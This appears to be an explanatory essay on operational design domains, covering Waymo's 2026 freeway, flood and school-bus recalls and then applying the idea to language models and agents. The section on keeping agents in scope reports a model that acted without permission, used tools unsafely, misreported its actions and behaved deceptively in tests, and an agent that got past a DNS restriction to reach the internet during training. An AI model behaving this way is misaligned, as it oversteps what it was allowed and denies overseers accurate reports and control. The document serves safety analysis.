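Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

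In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, Waymo explains that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

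The cars drove through these zones at speed, so their response after entry also failed. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during his ride in May he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Cars stay on the road during a recall of this kind. Waymo owns the cars and updated their software. The update was meant to make them better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more priority and slow the cars down when they might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Every affected car had the update by 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but press reports date the return to July.

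The entries began again in the autumn. The table combines Waymo's June filing with later figures from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed areas | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures |
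| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Changed where and when the cars operated, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide, after an order from California |

Three cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so someone can clear debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to get around them. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back.

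On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then said it had paused freeway rides in its other cities too. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the freeway-lane recall, and its freeway service was still suspended.

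### Were closures and floods inside the domain?

The DMV approved a wider ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* describes the change to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. The new ODD adds parts of northern and southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission approved Waymo's matching passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026, as confirmed in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

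Waymo declares its ODD in a written statement with maps. A map can show that Route 101 is inside the approved area, but not whether a lane is still within the ODD after a work crew cones it off overnight.

The recall filings are more informative about what Waymo expected its cars to handle. The June remedy mostly concerned recognising and responding to construction zones, so Waymo evidently expected cars to encounter them on ordinary freeway trips. The open lane beside the cones was part of the ODD, and the correct behaviour was to stay in it. On this reading, the cars that entered the construction zones failed inside the ODD.

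One could instead argue that a closed lane is outside the ODD. Entering one would then be an exit from the ODD, and the cars that didn't recognise the construction would have made undetected exits, which are usually the most dangerous kind. Both readings count against the safety claim, but they differ on which part of it failed.

The flood filing is clearer, because Waymo changed the boundary itself. It excluded "additional operating conditions" in which fast roads are more likely to be flooded. The word "additional" suggests that Waymo already excluded some conditions, but the road where its car encountered the flood was still inside the boundary.

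### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed and drove on, and the flood swept it away, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports.

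A monitor that only recognised flooded roads would have worked here but wouldn't have kept the car out of the water. The software also needed a rule to stop when the water might be too deep. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but a car that has slowed to 15 mph can still drive into deep water. The fault was therefore mostly in the chosen behaviour, although the written domain contributed by allowing the car to drive there in that weather.

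Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 affected cars on the same day. It added weather-related restrictions and changed the maps so that the cars would avoid fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA treated this remedy as temporary and asked Waymo to describe a final one in an amended filing.

The interim remedy may not have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A weather restriction depends on a forecast, but a blocked drain can flood a single street. The rule also concerned faster roads, so a slow street could flood without triggering it.

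### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

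Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The car had recognised the bus well enough to stop, but then followed the less important of two conflicting rules. A rulebook that ranked staying stopped above clearing the way would have prevented this, provided its writers had anticipated the case.

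The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Engineers who reviewed only the rule would have found no change in it.

A tester who counted only crashes wouldn't have caught this quickly either. The corrected software reached the whole fleet on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event on 22 September. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week for the fleet, the cars covered about 16 million miles in that time, and Waymo says the behaviour caused no collisions. The problem showed up as a rise in the number of times cars passed a bus with its stop arm out.

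Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin district had asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which would have removed school-bus hours from the domain.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the later changes worked and the first one didn't, but the inquiry has not reached a conclusion.

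### An officer out of sight and a city without power

The second recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weaker source, says the car had stopped as instructed but moved forward when passing traffic blocked its view, and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

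If this is right, the software recognised the signal but didn't keep acting on it. The Uber car in Tempe had a similar weakness, because its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements whenever it reclassified her. A test on separate images would miss both faults, since each image could be labelled correctly. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

CBS News reported that Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. It didn't give the cause, so it is hard to say whether the software failed to handle dark traffic lights or handled them too cautiously. The cars stopped, which is normally a minimal risk condition. One stopped car may be a minor nuisance, but dozens in a city without traffic lights can block ambulances.

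Fleets are vulnerable to this because a power cut affects many cars at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each asks remote staff for help once an hour. If each request takes a minute, about 17 staff are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car ask for help every five minutes at junctions where the traffic lights are out, the fleet needs 200 staff. With only 30 on duty, most cars would have to wait, and they would obstruct traffic while they did. A safety case based on the assumption that cars need help independently would badly underestimate the demand for staff.

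### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

Waymo responded to both the flood and the freeway entries by restricting where its cars could go. An operator can remove a road from the map the same day, as Waymo did after the flood, while engineers may need weeks to fix the software by retraining and testing a network.

Excluding a condition works only if the operator or the car can tell when that condition holds. Waymo can exclude freeways reliably because their locations are fixed. Closures are much harder to exclude. Waymo can route cars around scheduled ones, but crews also close lanes at short notice.

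Suppose the fleet would encounter 1,000 closed lanes a month and the software would fail to recognise 1% of them, which gives ten entries. If Waymo has advance notice of 900 closures and keeps its cars away from those, it can expect one entry instead of ten. To remove that last entry, it has to recognise every unscheduled closure or give up freeways entirely. (These figures are invented too.)

The events of early November fit this pattern. According to Infobae, Waymo had narrowed its scope to reduce exposure to closures three days before three more cars drove into coned-off areas. The reports don't establish whether those closures were missing from Waymo's information or the new restriction didn't work as intended. Waymo then excluded every freeway because it couldn't reliably exclude only the stretches with closures, even though the vast majority of freeway miles had no problem.

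Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could make passengers' journeys longer and change their fares. The pause also moves driving onto surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions, so counting avoided freeway entries overstates the safety benefit.

### Imminent hazard and a low crash rate

The DMV based its order on "recurring incursions" into construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. It stressed that the November entries came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). To regain freeway access, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

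Waymo says the construction-zone entries caused no injuries or collisions. It restricted its freeway service in May and notified regulators, and in November it paused freeway rides in other states, which went further than California required. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson describes the two latest recalls as standard steps while the company moves into more complex driving environments. Waymo also points to its much lower rates of serious and injury crashes than human drivers, and outside comparisons support the general claim.

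These positions are compatible because they concern different groups of trips. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Eleven entries in that period are about one for every 260,000 trips, which does sound isolated. But most trips can't encounter a freeway closure. If one trip in 20 used a freeway, the rate would be about one in 13,000 freeway trips, and it would be far higher among trips that passed a closure, which were the DMV's concern.

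We can learn almost nothing about closures from the overall crash rate, because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and closures make up a tiny share of the miles in any case. Even the absence of collisions is weak evidence. If every entry carries the same chance of a collision, eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a chance of up to 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high a risk for a crew working behind cones. Three of the cars entered on the same day, so the evidence is probably weaker still.

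The order could cause more injuries than it prevents if people who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway drive there themselves, and if Waymo's cars drive more safely than they do. Human drivers also crash into construction zones. This is a serious objection to the order, but judging it requires a comparison of freeway crash rates that includes construction zones, and no such comparison has been published.

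On the freeway, the DMV seems to have the better case. Thirteen entries in spring led to a software fix, and eleven more followed in autumn, so the DMV had good reason to want fresh evidence before trusting the next fix. Waymo's record is a much stronger argument for letting it continue on surface streets, which the order allows.

### Rules for restricting part of a service

The California DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that make such an order easier to tailor. According to Freedom Bunker, the rules let the department impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety. A regulator that could only approve or suspend a whole permit would have to either tolerate the freeway entries or stop service everywhere.

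The rules also let emergency officials set a temporary boundary by sending an operator an electronic request to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains. A company whose cars violate the boundary may have its permit restricted or suspended. This is a sensible way to exclude a condition that a car might not recognise, because a fire chief at the scene can identify it. It suits a burning building much better than a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over before anyone has drawn it on a map. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo during the break on 6 November.

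Police in California can now cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that manufacturers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before they can apply to deploy. This testing may expose common faults, but a car could easily complete both stages without meeting a flooded road or an officer who steps behind a lorry.

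On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. According to Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, Morrison called this unacceptable and threatened enforcement if companies didn't fix it. Developers had until the end of July to propose solutions.

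NHTSA is also updating its vehicle safety standards. The changes described in dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) could remove requirements for steering wheels, pedals and windscreen wipers in cars that have no human driver. They don't set a test for how such a car should behave when it reaches a fire engine or a closed lane, so for now the agency has to deal with failures in these situations largely through investigations and recalls.

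Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had used the phrase "edge case" for a car that drove around a school bus in 2025. A company can leave snow out of its ODD and operate in Phoenix, but a fire or a crash can happen on any street, so a taxi service can't avoid emergency scenes by redrawing its map. Its cars have to recognise them and respond well.

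## Can general-purpose models have an operational design domain?

Waymo could remove freeways from its cars' domain within a day because a map shows which roads are freeways. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable map of its uses. One customer may use the model to translate a menu, another to write code and a third to ask about chest pain. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can make a useful safety claim about such a model until someone chooses a particular use for it.

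### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that most audits of AI systems examine general properties without stating the conditions in which the system will operate. She says this omission makes the risks of a general-purpose model intractable to assess, because the model has too many applications, each with its own hazards. It also leaves customers unable to tell when the model is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

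Khlaaf thinks that assessors of AI should choose an application, write an ODD for it and assess the risks within that ODD, rather than begin by trying to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, without a standard assessment for vehicles in general. A company that uses the same model in a bank and a hospital needs two assessments, because even a hazard common to both can have different causes and consequences.

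Driving conditions such as rainfall don't help define an operational design domain for a general-purpose model, so Khlaaf proposes five other categories. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a nurse checks each draft before sending it.

| Category | What it covers | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field and the particular use | Human health: replies to adult outpatients about appointments and existing prescriptions |
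| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, checks, supplies or is affected by the system | Patients, nurses, the hospital and the company that supplies the model |
| Vector | Where a hazard can enter or spread | The patient's message, the medical record, the model and the screen where the nurse approves drafts |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might harm disproportionately | Patients who are older, disabled or pregnant, or who write in a second language |
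| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Medical records, computer systems and nurses' time |

The assessors go through combinations of these entries and ask what could go wrong. Khlaaf's sample entry is for a skin cancer detection network that may miss a cancer on non-white skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. She rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. The hospital might add an entry for a draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner because the patient's record lists the blood thinner only by its brand name. The assessors then propose mitigations, rate the hazard again and repeat the process.

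The second category raises the question of what the nurse's role is. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a human in the loop and warns that companies often leave the role vague. If the hospital relies on the nurse to correct errors, she needs time to read the record as well as the draft. With 300 drafts in a six-hour shift, she would have 72 seconds for each.

Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability of each hazard and doesn't test the method on a deployed system. Her argument is also weaker for hazards that depend on what a model can do for anyone who has access to it. In September 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. With the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without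 human help. OpenAI didn't need an ODD to establish this, and an ODD wouldn't constrain a criminal using the model. But the finding doesn't help the hospital estimate how often a draft will contain a wrong dose.

### Meeting requirements and being safe

Khlaaf also argues that doing what its makers intended does not make a model safe. Value alignment researchers try to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match human values. Khlaaf calls this a system requirement, because it expresses what people want from the system. Safety engineers ask whether the system harms anyone, which it may do by working exactly as intended.

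For example, the hospital might require drafts to be polite, accurate and relevant to the question. A father who manages his 16-year-old daughter's account asks whether her prescription is ready, and the model drafts a reply that names her contraceptive pill. The draft meets every requirement but harms the daughter. The hospital could score thousands of drafts against its requirements without noticing this hazard, but asking who else reads the replies might reveal it quickly. The hospital could then add a safety requirement that replies to shared accounts never name a medicine.

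Khlaaf argues that a system needs a risk assessment however good its intent, because well-meant specifications still lead to harms that nobody has explored. The hospital's case supports her. An alignment researcher could answer that a model with good values would have protected the daughter's privacy, but the model may have no way of knowing that the father reads the account.

### When the use changes faster than the list

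Critics object that any list of uses soon goes out of date. A patient can paste in a letter from another hospital, ask for help with a benefits claim or write in a language the nurse can't read. The hospital can also change the model's instructions in an afternoon or connect the model to the appointment system, and either change could create uses the assessors didn't consider.

The usual reply is that the deployer can limit what the system does, even if it can't limit what people write. The hospital can let the model read only the record of the patient who sent the message, and give it no means of sending replies or changing prescriptions. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, so if a deceptive message causes the model to request someone else's record, the database won't supply it.

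This reply works best when the harm comes from an action. Much of the danger in the hospital's system comes from the draft's text, and restricting the model's tools cannot stop it from writing the wrong dose.

Several proposals from 2026 develop the idea for agents, language models that can use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

### A written envelope for an agent

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" as a list of five elements:

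$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$$

Their example is an agent that helps a financial company comply with the law.

- $\Pi$ is the set of permitted actions. The agent may flag suspicious transactions, file two kinds of report and escalate cases, but it may not approve loans or execute trades.
- $\Sigma$ is the domain scope, meaning the subjects it may reason about, such as money laundering and sanctions.
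- $\Phi$ is the set of safety properties that must hold in every run, such as never telling a customer that the company has reported them for suspicious activity.
- $\Gamma$ is the set of governance constraints, meaning the regulations that apply.
- $\Lambda$ is the autonomy level. At L0 a person approves every action, and at L3 the agent acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. This agent is at L2, so it acts alone within its limits but escalates when it is uncertain.

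A run complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the permitted subjects and satisfies all the safety properties and regulations. The envelope therefore includes required behaviour, whereas an ODD lists only conditions. If the agent tells a customer about a report, assessors should count that as a failure rather than an exit from the domain.

To test an agent, software generates scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules, and a language model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes fewer can't go into service. A signed certificate covers only the exact versions of the agent, its model and the ontology used in the test. The thresholds fit poorly with the definition, because an agent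 could violate a safety property in one scenario out of 20 and still be approved.

Tuan and Sanyal piloted part of this process, the writing of test scenarios. They compared four methods across five combinations of industry and country, and generated 1,800 scenarios in total.

| What the scenario-writing model received | Share of 125 regulatory requirements covered | Share of 25 planted faults detected in test runs |
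|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| The same, plus invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| The same role and industry, plus text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The same role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented users did, including when two other models wrote the scenarios. It also covered more than the other two methods, but those differences were not statistically significant, and the study found no significant differences in fault detection. Even the best method covered only about half of the requirements, well below the framework's 95% minimum. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark either.

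The evidence has other weaknesses. In the main experiment, the same language model wrote the scenarios and judged the results. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The pilot didn't measure whether approved agents do less harm in service.

Tuan and Sanyal also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers in the background. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Both the task and the subject were permitted, so a list of permissions would not have caught the error.

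### Three layers with separate guarantees

An agent's plan may be acceptable when someone requests it but unsafe by the time the agent carries it out. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They illustrate this with a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it.

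The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that breaks a rule or is based on a misreading of the request, such as one that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer compares current conditions with an ODD that includes access rules and privacy as well as light and obstacles. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. If conditions move outside the ODD, this layer can restrict the plan, hand control to a person or trigger a minimal risk condition. The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment, for example by stopping the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

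Each layer has a contract like those for the emergency braking system in ScenicProver. The user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the operational layer assumes this when it makes its own guarantee. If $U$, $O$ and $F$ are the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O)$$

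With the paper's illustrative figures, this is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96$, or about 0.857. A developer who knows only the layers' separate success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 can still claim at least

$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$$

however the failures are related. If the operational layer's rate drops to 0.75, this minimum falls to 0.62. Raising the other two rates to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

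Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments, and their illustrative figures are inconsistent. A second exact formula gives 0.826 for the same robot, not 0.857. The paper also presents a formula as a lower bound, but it gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact 0.826. That formula adds back the failures that pairs of layers share but doesn't subtract those that all three share, so it is an upper bound. A developer who used it to certify a robot could overstate the robot's safety.

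Real probabilities would be hard to estimate because each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, and several layers may use the same language model and so fail together. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no existing statistical method handles all of this, and that a developer who replaces the model has to estimate the probabilities again.

The hospital's system has no movement to control, so the case for exactly three layers is less convincing. It still needs something like the operational layer to decide whether a message belongs to its domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark, OffTopicEval, in which leading language models failed to detect about 12% of direct questions from outside their domain and 71% of disguised ones. If the hospital receives 50 direct questions from outside the domain each day and its model misses 12%, about six will get through.

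### Rules for agents with one job

It is much easier to write rules for an agent with a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety or security requirements, and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only five had checkable rules that applied to all of the agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with narrow jobs, although 55 of the 80 benchmarks were for general-purpose agents. This supports Khlaaf's argument, but benchmarks reflect what researchers chose to study, not necessarily what is possible.

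The team then examined the rules for three narrow agents and judged which of those rules ordinary code could enforce. One such rule is that an airline's agent may cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer who is asking.

| Agent | Relevant requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
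| All | 126 | 93 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed only simple checks. When the agents received the rules only as written instructions, they broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. Hong and colleagues suggest the reason is that a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try a safe alternative.

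Better models help too. In the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Newer models may do better still, but a lower violation rate doesn't rule out a particular action the way a check in code can.

Of the three agents, the medical assistant is the closest to the hospital's system, and it had the lowest share of rules that code could enforce. Language models wrote those rules for the study, so the rules may differ from a real hospital's. The requirements that code couldn't enforce across all three agents concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a procedure and common-sense judgement. Invented facts are probably the main danger in replies to patients.

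Developers can sometimes reword a rule so that code can enforce it. For example, an airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but deciding whether a customer has asked requires judgement. The airline could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A program can check this easily, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not get compensation.

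### Keeping to the authorised scope

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. According to Mint, during tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. None of these accounts gives a failure rate.

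The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that treats a missing permission as another obstacle will tend to leave its scope more often as it becomes more persistent, so a deployer shouldn't rely on written instructions alone to define that scope.

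Technical restrictions can also have gaps. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent (a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to work offline during training got past a restriction on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The monitor worked, but a fast agent could do a great deal in that time.

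### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU AI Act of 2024 also relies on a declared use. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The intended purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

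Like an ODD under J3016, an intended purpose describes what the makers intend, not what the system achieves. The duty to consider misuse goes further than an ODD. But a provider can describe a purpose in ordinary words, such as "drafting replies to outpatients", without measurable limits. The Act also relies heavily on deployers following the instructions, whereas a driverless car has to detect for itself that it is leaving its ODD.

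The Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. When someone builds such a model into a system, the duties for that system depend on its purpose. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so if the hospital began using its reply-drafting system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system. This is close to Khlaaf's view that each use needs its own assessment, although the Act requires much less for most low-risk uses.

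### What carries over from driving

A general-purpose model probably can't have an ODD in the sense used for cars, but a particular deployment can have part of one. The hospital can state which clinics, patients, languages and tools its system covers, and which model version it uses. It can also specify what the system does at the boundary, such as passing the message to a nurse without a draft.

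Many of the most important conditions cannot be measured with an instrument, as rainfall can with a rain gauge. The hospital might limit the system to non-urgent messages, but a patient could write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? The stairs are leaving me breathless." This is a routine request that may also describe an emergency. Software that sorts such messages would probably use another language model, which could misjudge them too. Code can check the patient's age or the name of the clinic exactly, but it is hard to tell from these whether the message is urgent.

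General-purpose models also have no settled safe state to fall back on. A car that has pulled over is usually safer than one that keeps driving in conditions it can't handle. If the hospital's system stops drafting, a patient who only wants to move an appointment loses little by waiting, but the breathless patient could die before a nurse reads her message. An automatic reply telling everyone to call an ambulance if they feel unwell would be cautious, but many patients would learn to ignore it.

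When an agent takes actions, stopping halfway can also do harm. If an agent cancels a patient's old prescription but stops before issuing the new one, the patient may run out of medicine. Engineers can make the two changes take effect together or not at all, as databases often do. This works for the hospital's own records, but not if the agent has already emailed an outside pharmacy. The hospital therefore has to work out a safe way to stop for each task it gives the agent.
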